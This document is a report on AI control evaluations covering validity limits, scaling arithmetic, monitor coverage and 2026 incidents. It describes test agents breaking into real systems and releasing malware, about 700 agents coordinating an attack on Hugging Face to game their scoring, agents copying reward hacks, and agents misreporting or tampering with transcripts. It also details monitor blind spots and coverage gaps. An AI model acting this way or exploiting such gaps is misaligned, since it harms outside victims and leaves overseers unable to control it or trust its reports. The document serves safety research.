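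Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist who worked on secure operating systems, became the certificate's best-known critic. The profile described its environment as one of "moderate" risk. Shapiro (2002) called that word very unfortunate in a mailing-list post, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, and blamed it on a kind of "grade inflation". He wrote that the Common Criteria community worried people would think assurance was impossibly hard, so it modestly exaggerated what the levels achieved.

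Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people often overstate what an assurance level means for a product's security. That is fair, since the profile accurately stated the assumptions behind the certificate. But a buyer who saw only "Level 4" had no reason to suspect that the certificate assumed friendly users, which excluded much of the product's real use.

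Vendors have reasons to draw limits like this, since they choose and pay the laboratory and a narrow claim is easier to certify. Patel describes products whose most-used features fell outside the certified boundary, and security targets that replace a function with an assumption, such as that the customer's own directory will handle logins. A control evaluation could do the same by assuming that human reviewers will recognise every attack the monitor flags. Each assumption may be reasonable, but enough of them would leave evaluators little to test.

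A developer who declares a validity envelope should therefore publish how much of its real use falls inside it. If a control result applies only to agents without internet access, and 80% of the company's agent tasks use the internet, the result covers a fifth of the work. The developer should also put the attacker's grade next to the headline result, just as the EUCC label must show the product's AVA_VAN level.

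### When the product is the attacker

Patel discusses products with AI components but does not adapt the Common Criteria to AI control, and nobody else appears to have done so. The adaptation below is therefore a proposal.

All five factors have counterparts in a control evaluation. Expertise corresponds to the control levels that match a red team to a model, and equipment corresponds to affordances. Knowledge of the product corresponds to what the model knows about its safeguards. Time and opportunity correspond to how long one copy runs and how many attempts it gets before somebody catches it. The Common Criteria method treats a two-week attack on a key as impossible if the owner changes the key every week. Regular resets could stop a hostile agent's longer attacks in the same way.

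Reporting leftover weaknesses would suit AI control evaluations well. FMV's *scheme note 22 vulnerability assessment*, from the Swedish certification scheme, requires evaluators to report known weaknesses that only an attacker one grade stronger could exploit. Control evaluators could list the attacks that worked only when the red team used a skill the model lacks. When the model acquires that skill, the developer will already know which safeguards will fail.

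Publishing the limits of a control evaluation might show a hostile model where to attack. The Common Criteria have dealt with this problem for years, since the EUCC publishes security targets but lets vendors remove proprietary technical details first. AI developers could likewise publish the conditions under which a result holds and withhold the details of how their monitors work. The red team should then know everything published, because the model may have read it too.

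The scoring transfers badly to AI agents because it assumes an outsider who has to gain access, and an agent working inside a company already has it. If an unmonitored agent has standard tools and runs enough parallel copies to finish an attack within a day, time, opportunity and equipment all score 0. Expertise and knowledge can add at most 8 and 11 points, so the attack can't score more than 19. A system can't claim AVA_VAN.4 if such an attack succeeds, however skilled it was. Monitoring the agent and restricting its permissions can raise the score, but a developer would need a new table to work out by how much.

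The biggest difference is that in a control evaluation the attacker is part of the product. Fixing a flaw in a router makes it safer without improving its attackers, but an AI company that releases a better model also releases a better attacker. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, as in the leak example, it improves too, and only a new test can show whether the attacker or the monitor improved more.

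Under the EU's definition, almost any new model would be a major change, because it may weaken the assurance. Each release would need a re-evaluation, and if that takes months, the company might already have replaced the model by the time it is finished. Patel raises this problem for software that vendors update every week. One option he mentions is to certify a small, stable core and accept that everything around it changes. For an AI agent, the core could be the sandbox and the permissions, which don't depend on the model running inside them. The developer could evaluate these thoroughly once and repeat the red-team test for every new model. The old model's result would lapse on the day the new one replaces it.

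## From a test sample to a full deployment

Even if a company never replaces its model, it can use the model more than a control result covers. Evaluators might run a few thousand attacks in a test, while the agent goes on to do millions of tasks. The control safety case for the leak example requires a conservative extrapolation from the test to the deployment, but does not specify how much larger the deployment can be.

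### What clean runs can show

Suppose the safeguards stop every attack in n test runs. If the runs are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators can rule out any p that makes this chance less than 5%, with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound is therefore 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 further attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. So even after a clean test three times the size of the deployment, a failure in the deployment may be more likely than not.

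The leak example allows a 1% chance of any leak over the whole deployment. For a deployment with N attempts, the failure rate has to be below about 0.01/N, and showing this takes about 300N clean runs. A million attempts would need 300 million clean runs, which is too many for a practical trial.

Repeated runs can also make a sample look bigger than it is. If 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and every repeat of a task ends the same way, the evaluators have only 30 independent results, and their upper bound is about 10%.

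Similar arithmetic can wrongly suggest that a model is aligned if a misaligned model could recognise the tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) criticises a naive argument in which an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned model would misbehave on 1% of inputs, independently each time. On these assumptions, 1,000 clean tests reduce the odds of misalignment to below 1 in 20,000. But a misaligned model that recognised every test would also pass all 1,000, so the odds would still be even. A control evaluation avoids this mistake because its stand-in for a misaligned model attacks during the test, but it still has to allow for a developer who reacts to a failed attack.

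### When the first catch ends the deployment

*Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for attempts at catastrophe, partly because developers would respond to a failed attempt. It instead splits the risk into the chance that the model ever makes a competent attempt and the chance that an attempt then succeeds before the developer catches one.

Suppose the safeguards catch each attempt with probability c, every attempt they miss succeeds, and the developer shuts everything down at the first catch. The first attempt succeeds with probability 1 − c, the first two both succeed with probability (1 − c)², and so on. If the model keeps trying, the expected number of successes is

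(1 − c) + (1 − c)² + (1 − c)³ + … = (1 − c)/c

With c = 0.8, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.25, and the chance of at least one is 20%. The formula does not include the number of tasks. As long as c stays the same, an agent that does ten million tasks poses no more risk than one that does ten thousand, because its first failed attack ends its deployment.

That result assumes that every copy of the agent stops as soon as one attempt is caught. If M attempts run before anyone responds, the expected number of successes is M(1 − c). With c = 0.8 and M = 100, that is 20 successes, 80 times the earlier figure. Many copies running in parallel can reach 100 attempts quickly. The table below assumes 100 attempts an hour across all copies.

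| Time from first attempt to shutdown | Attempts | Expected successes if safeguards catch 80% | Expected successes if safeguards catch 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first catch stops everything | Varies | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 minutes | 5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 15 minutes | 25 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 1 hour | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 day | 2,400 | 480 | 24 |

Safeguards that catch 99% of attempts but take 15 minutes to stop the agents do no better than safeguards that catch 80% and stop them immediately. The declared limits should therefore include response time, because readers can't judge safeguards by detection rate alone. A company that kept the same monitor and detection rate but stopped staffing the night shift could move from the 15-minute row to near the bottom of the table.

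A developer may also be unwilling to shut down a valuable system after one catch. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* suggests that continuing to use the system would probably add only one to five times the risk already run, because blatant attacks are much easier to prevent once the developer has an example. In the 80% case with an immediate response, that would mean another 0.25 to 1.25 expected successes. This is a guess, and a developer that relies on it should state in advance what it will do after a catch.

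Being able to stop every copy of a model after catching one is an advantage that defenders don't usually have. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) points out that hard defences force an attacker to make many attempts, each of which risks detection, but that there may be many attackers. Suppose an attacker has to break three defences in turn, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of detection. The attacker gets through all three undetected about 11% of the time. With 100 unrelated attackers, about 11 get through, and catching one does little to stop the rest. Copies of one model share weights, so catching one is a good reason to suspect them all.

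### Harm that builds up over hours

Some harms take more than one bad action. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an agent that works in separate iterations and must take a certain number of bad actions to sabotage research. The paper estimates the expected number of bad actions in one iteration using the agent's error rate, the number of actions it takes, and the delay before further training corrects it.

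For example, an agent with an error rate of 0.1% that takes 2,000 actions per iteration will take two bad actions on average. If sabotage needs ten bad actions, and errors are independent, the chance of reaching ten in one iteration is about 1 in 20,000. Over five isolated iterations, the chance that any one of them reaches ten is about 1 in 4,000. But if bad actions from all five could add up, the expected number would be ten and the chance of sabotage about 54%. The sketch therefore relies on resetting the agent and the datacentre between iterations. According to the sketch, a system might interfere with the reset, or iterations might coordinate without communicating because they run on the same underlying system.

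Long sessions can also change how an agent behaves. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that failed in ways the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it to a limited group after building new evaluations and monitoring whole sessions. It concluded that evaluations should match the length of real sessions. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, so passing a hundred one-hour tests doesn't show how an agent will behave in a hundred-hour session.

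### Forecasting the weakest moment

If a patient model saves its one attack for the task where the safeguards are weakest, the relevant c is the catch rate on that task. The number of tasks then matters again, because a million tasks will probably include a better opportunity for an attack than a thousand will.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the worst case in a large deployment from a small sample. They studied prompts to chatbots, without control measures. A prompt that gets a harmless answer on one try might get a harmful one about once in ten thousand tries, so they estimated this chance for each prompt instead of recording only whether a single answer was harmful. Even a test without failures then provides information about how close the model came to failing.

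The extrapolation uses the ten prompts in the sample that are most likely to produce the behaviour. On a suitable scale, the chance for the worst prompt rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 produces the behaviour once in 10⁶ answers, and the worst in 1,000 once in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.67 for the worst prompt in 10,000 (once in 460 answers) and about 1.78 for the worst in 100,000 (once in 60).

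In formal terms, a prompt with chance p gets the score ψ = −log(−log p). The method fits a line to the ten highest scores,

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of prompts with a score of at least ψ. Putting the number of deployment prompts in place of n gives a forecast of the worst score among them.

Most of the tests concerned requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of their forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence.

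The method also worked for multiple-choice questions on seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. For these, Jones and colleagues varied the background instructions given to the model and forecast the highest chance that it would pick the misaligned answer. The average error was 5 percentage points. It rose to 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

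The forecasts were for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the sample contained. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but they lacked the resources to check. A tenfold error also matters when the accepted risk is 1%, because a forecast of 0.5% could then mean a real risk of 5%.

The method's main assumption is that the test prompts and the deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study adversaries who adapt to the model. Evaluators could apply the method to control by estimating how often the red team's best attack gets past the safeguards on each test task, then extrapolating to the deployment task where that rate is highest. A hostile model doesn't usually choose which tasks it gets, so the same-distribution assumption is somewhat plausible. But the forecast would cover only tasks of the same kind and attacks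 the red team had found.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives an idea of how accurate forecasts from simulated deployments are in real use. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors could be about ten times bigger. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a run of a million.

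Williams and colleagues' least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked for had a much smaller effect. This is encouraging for extrapolation over a few months of similar use, but OpenAI warns that past traffic may not match use after a new tool or a major product change.

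Other researchers are trying to measure rarer behaviour directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that repeated sampling is impractical at this scale and uses rare-event statistics to reduce the number of samples needed. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, work towards the most extreme behaviour in steps. For example, they might find the prompts that produce the worst 10% of answers, search near those for the worst 10% again, and continue. Four such steps reach behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Some of their estimates took as few as 200 evaluations.

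Eshra and colleagues tested the method on overlong and repetitive answers, but not yet on anything like sabotage. The estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, so they present them as a common measure for comparing models and warn against reading them as rates in real use. Even with more efficient sampling, a developer cannot know which tasks its agents will get next year.

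### When agents copy one another

All these calculations assume that adding agents adds opportunities but doesn't change how each agent behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see one another's work, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were told not to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

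In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Each network had 191 agents that were not planted. From the 2% rate among agents without cheating neighbours, an evaluator would have expected about 4 of these 191 to cheat, but at a 30% rate about 57 would.

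The number of agents had little effect by itself. When the shared record was empty, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Every task was a coding problem with a faulty test, and cheating to pass a test is very different from sabotaging a company, so the percentages shouldn't be used in a safety case. But the results show that a deployment of connected agents can behave differently from the same agents tested one at a time.

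One of the experiments also undermines the assumption that catching an attempt ends it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so c was above 99% by the reviewer's figures. But the rejected work still led to new attempts. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked "rejected", 59 went on to cheat themselves. A developer who relies on the first catch therefore has to stop the other copies, or at least keep them from learning from the one it caught. Vaid did not test whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the spread.

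Resets may help here too. When agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared.

Other experiments disagree somewhat about how much group size matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had language models play a simple coordination game. The groups developed biases that the individual models did not have, and the effect of size was non-linear and differed between models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly as groups got larger,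 so large groups were probably at least as prone to collective misalignment as groups of 50. These results give an evaluator some support for extrapolating from 50 connected agents to 500, but almost none for extrapolating from a single agent.

### Writing the limit down

A scale limit could have four parts. The table gives values for an imaginary company whose agents write software.

| Quantity | Example of a limit | What may go wrong beyond it |
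|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 200,000 in total | The agents meet a task on which the safeguards are weaker than on any the evaluators considered |
| Parallel copies | 20 at once, in groups of 5 that can read one another's work | More attacks run before anyone responds, and bad behaviour spreads between copies |
| Hours | 8 hours per session, then a reset | Bad actions add up, and the agent loses track of its instructions |
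| Time to respond | 15 minutes from the first attempt to a full stop, day and night | More attacks succeed before the shutdown |

The company should set the number of copies and the response time together. If each copy could make four attempts an hour, 20 copies would make 20 attempts in 15 minutes, and with safeguards that catch 99% of attempts, the expected number of successes would be 0.2. With 200 copies it would be 2, and the company would have to stop all the copies within 90 seconds to get back to 0.2. It could therefore declare a limit of five copy-hours (the number of copies multiplied by the hours before a full stop) and decide for itself whether to run fewer copies or respond faster.

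A developer can check most of this from its own logs, and a scheduler can block a twenty-first copy from starting. That makes scale much easier to enforce than a limit on capability, because a model might hide what it can do. Response time is harder to check because it starts at the first attempt, which the developer may notice late or not at all. The developer can rehearse the part of the response that follows an alarm by triggering one at three in the morning and timing how long the agents take to stop.

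The company will probably reach the limit on tasks before any other, because engineers give more work to tools they like. At 10,000 tasks a month, it would reach the limit of 200,000 in 20 months. At 50,000 tasks a month, it would reach the limit in four months and need new evidence by then, even if the model and the safeguards hadn't changed.

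## Cases from 2026 in which the tested conditions did not hold

A company can count its agents and their working hours from its own logs, but it is harder to track what the agents can reach. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI learned that test agents they thought were isolated had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, not running control evaluations, and relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. Control results also depend on claims about what agents can reach, and the incidents give some idea of how long such a claim can be false before anyone notices.

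### A simulation with an internet connection

Anthropic tests its Claude models on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. In the exercises that went wrong, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment it was using (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). While searching for the text, the models broke into real organisations' systems. One reached a database of live records, and another released malicious software to the public, which 15 real systems ran.

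The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's released products, because the company wanted to measure their full ability. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, to keep the models isolated.

Anthropic discovered its own incidents only because OpenAI had one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. The search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August, when it was gathering records for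 METR. The two victims it had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed the incidents either.

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it generally used software to review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The four incidents involved seven runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 7% chance of including at least one of them, and a random 10% sample about a 52% chance. The software would also have had to detect the problem in the transcripts it reviewed.

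The open connection would have been much easier to find than the harm it led to, because it was available to every run that used the misconfigured machines, while the harm occurred in only a handful of runs. An engineer could have found the connection before the first run by trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment. Anthropic lists careful checks of this kind among the measures that would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A developer who declares that its agents have no internet access should test that claim directly, because months can pass before an agent does something bad enough to expose the error.

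### How Anthropic judged the models

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had reasoned as if they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it judged instead that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, continuing the task even when this could cause harm. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own account.

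The most worrying evidence concerned Claude Mythos 5, the model that released the malicious software. Anthropic restarted it from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the earlier part of the transcript, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

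The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It also found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions, coordinate with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. People running a control evaluation, however, have to allow for a model that would do all three, so they should expect to find out even later than Anthropic did that a condition did not hold.

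Anthropic's alignment tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, because the company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. It has since built one. In that test, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run the model had concluded, this time correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The test therefore can't establish how the newer models would behave on the real internet.

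### Agents that were supposed to work alone

The OpenAI incident concerned another common assumption, that copies of a model cannot communicate. Clymer's case for control relies partly on it.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 8 July, OpenAI started experiments with tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that got these looked for ways to cheat. One of these agents set up a message board in an internal service that OpenAI ran for its agents.

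By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to find out how their tasks would be scored so they could fool the scoring program. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined it. They recognised that it was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help the group.

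The agents also divided the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time.

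Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and an agent has a 5% chance of making each one per run. A single agent makes all three about once in 8,000 runs, so the chance that any of 100 isolated agents does so is about 1.2%. If the 100 agents can share what they find, each discovery has to be made only once, and the chance that the group makes all three is about 98%, so an evaluator who assumed isolation would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 80.

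Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The attack took about two and a half days, so it could have begun and ended within that week.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at 7 to 13 July. Their count of 1,200 agents therefore covers only one message board in one week. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that no redaction affected their conclusions except where noted.

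A list of each agent's tools might not have revealed the problem. The service was normal for one agent to use, and became a way to communicate only because many agents used it at once. A declared limit on affordances should therefore list both each agent's tools and everything the agents share, including storage and software services. The developer can then test isolation directly by having one agent leave a harmless marker wherever it can write and checking whether another agent can read it.

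### Control debt

OpenAI's agents opened a channel that the company did not intend. Developers may also connect their agents on purpose, because connected agents are more useful. The term "control debt" appeared in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It refers to engineering shortcuts that each make sense at the time but together leave a company unable to rely on its control measures.

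Shared memory is the clearest example. Suppose evaluators test agents that can't communicate and estimate a leak probability of 0.4%. Six months later, engineers give the agents a common memory so that they don't have to relearn every project. The memory passes a security review, which checks that it is encrypted, that only the right accounts can open it and that somebody audits its use. But one agent can now leave information for another, so the 0.4% estimate no longer applies.

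Several other shortcuts have the same effect:

- Engineers give agents long-lasting credentials because issuing new ones for every task is slow. A safeguard that reviews actions afterwards may then come too late.
- The company keeps logs to find bugs and deletes them after a week, so nobody can run a better monitor over old activity.
- Agents help to rewrite the monitoring software, which means that the model under suspicion has worked on its own safeguards.
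- An alarm posts a message to a staff channel, but nobody in the channel clearly has the authority to stop the agents.

None of these choices causes a visible failure, so the company may discover the problem only when it begins to suspect a model and tries to use the control measures it tested. By then, teams will have built their work around the shared memory and will resist losing it. The company also can't recover logs it didn't keep. Anthropic was able to find its January incident in August because it still had the transcripts, which a one-week retention limit would have deleted.

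The argument is a thought experiment set in 2027, and it does not measure how much any shortcut weakens a control result. Some of the shortcuts are ordinary security faults that a careful company would fix anyway. Shared memory is the more persuasive case because it can pass a security review and still invalidate the evaluation.

One proposed remedy is to publish the assumptions about deployment next to the result, which comes close to declaring an operating domain. Another is a drill in which the company asks whether its tested safeguards could run on its real systems tomorrow, and lists any obstacles. Evaluators could also repeat the test under messier conditions, with some logs missing or with memory shared between copies. Suppose they tested shared memory before engineers connected it. If the catch rate fell from 99% to 98%, the developer might accept the change and adjust the estimate.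 If it fell to 60%, the declared limits would have to prohibit shared memory.

### How much traffic the monitors covered

Coverage, the share of a system's real activity to which the control measures apply, can also be lower than a company assumes. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an attempt by the two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, to measure coverage at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They wanted to know what fraction of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could, in principle, disable or get around the monitoring. They read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the instructions given to its monitors, interviewed about a dozen staff, and wrote a 61-page report for the company.

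*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reported that the estimated share of agent traffic eligible for monitoring varied by route. One route was the Responses API, an interface through which programs send work to OpenAI's models. For agents using it inside the company, on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, and it could have been too high or too low. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 99.2%. A control result obtained with Codex would therefore provide little evidence about agents using the Responses API.

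The earlier figure of 0.01 expected successes, for safeguards that catch 99% of attacks and stop everything at the first catch, assumed full coverage. If attacks were spread evenly over all traffic, it would rise to about 0.07 with 94% coverage and 0.35 with 75%. Unmonitored traffic would then account for most of the risk, and a better monitor would barely help. A model that could tell which of its traffic was unmonitored could attack there and succeed more often. The monitors may also read less than all the eligible traffic.

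The researchers also found weaknesses in the monitoring itself, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's recent actions unmonitored. OpenAI has since said it has patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), but METR has not evaluated the fixes.

The findings apply to the system as it was on and before 21 July. Rein and Kaufman did not assess changes that OpenAI was already making during the exercise, and their account came out three months later, on 22 October. Readers therefore can't treat 75% to 94% as OpenAI's coverage in October or assume that coverage had improved by then. Rein and Kaufman gave their result a small validity envelope by stating the date and what they left out. They could also have said which changes to the monitoring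 would call for a new estimate.

### Who or what reports the exit

A self-driving car has to detect that it is leaving its operating domain. The closest equivalent would be an AI agent that notices it is online when it should not be, stops work and reports it. Anthropic's research model did stop, and it makes sense to train agents to do so. A developer should take such a report seriously, but can't treat the lack of one as evidence that the agent is still within its limits.

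Even an agent that checks carefully can be wrong about whether its environment is real. Before it stopped, Anthropic's research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and decided that it was in a replica of the entire internet. Mythos 5 had better evidence but reasoned its way to dismissing it. A developer that relies on the agent to report the problem also can't count on a hostile agent to do so, because a report would bring in people who might shut it down.

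A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can make the same mistakes as the agent. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it had accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

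With the research model, by contrast, the monitor caught the incident because the model had written about the harm it was doing, and flagged nothing when shown only the actions. A developer could run the monitor both ways and investigate anything either run flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

The records may also be false. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misreported the agent's actions in some places, though always on a small scale. At least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the program they thought would score them, not people. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) notes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers. But he wants developers to treat everything an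 agent produces as untrusted, including its reasoning, and to protect the systems that record and display that output as security-critical infrastructure. In *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*, Constantin (2026) quotes METR's standard for such monitoring, which must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks".

The best place to detect an exit from the tested conditions is therefore somewhere the agent can't write to. A network gateway can record a connection to the outside world whether or not the agent identifies it correctly. After the July incidents, Anthropic built an automatic check for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Of the measures in these cases, this check is the closest to a car's system for detecting the edge of its domain. It suits conditions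 with a clear physical sign, such as an open connection, but it would not detect that a model had become more capable than its red team.

On 19 November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) proposed a way to check that a developer's monitors work, writing on behalf of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* sets out six claims about a developer's monitoring for independent evaluators to test from inside the company. Three are that monitors run in every internal setting where the developer uses its models, that they would detect agents operating without the developer's authority, and that the monitors themselves can be trusted.

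Evaluators can look for evidence against each of these conditions. A single unmonitored setting disproves the claim of full coverage, so OpenAI would have failed that test in July. Evaluators can test detection by planting attacks. Trust in the monitor is the hardest to establish, because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and a monitor related to the agents may share their faults. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a version of this problem because they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the transcripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. One AI analysis failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive, though the investigators saw no evidence that this failure was deliberate.

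The limits of a control result could be stated as claims like Apollo's: no agent in scope can reach the internet, no copy can read what another has written, and monitors cover at least 95% of traffic. An evaluator could try to disprove each one. Apollo's proposal covers only detection and disclosure, not containment, so control evaluators would need to add the first two claims themselves.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert the measures meant to align or control them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo's earlier *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such arrangements may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence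 on the company's decisions.

Six embedded evaluators can't watch everything. When Anthropic widened its search after the fourth incident, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and the first stage selected 9.2 million for closer review. At five minutes each, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 380 years to read them, and Anthropic used Claude for this review instead. Embedded evaluators are more useful for testing whether the automatic detectors work, for instance by deliberately opening a forbidden connection.

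Such a test should run until the agent has stopped. Rein links to a case in which one of OpenAI's agents contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

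## Risk reports that state their own scope

A developer can write down in advance which changes would put a test's conclusion in doubt, instead of waiting for a detector to signal that the test's conditions no longer hold. Anthropic has done this since October 2025 in reports on the danger from its own models. These reports are the nearest thing in current practice to a declared validity envelope, although they are not control evaluations. Anthropic argues partly from its safeguards, but also from its models' limited skill and apparent good intentions, which a control evaluation does not rely on.

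### The pilot report and its conditions

Anthropic (2025) finalised a pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 on 26 October 2025. The report covered harmful actions that the model might take of its own accord and that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It gave no figure, because it did not think the routes to catastrophe were understood well enough for its staff to agree on one.

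Anthropic made three general claims:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
- On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

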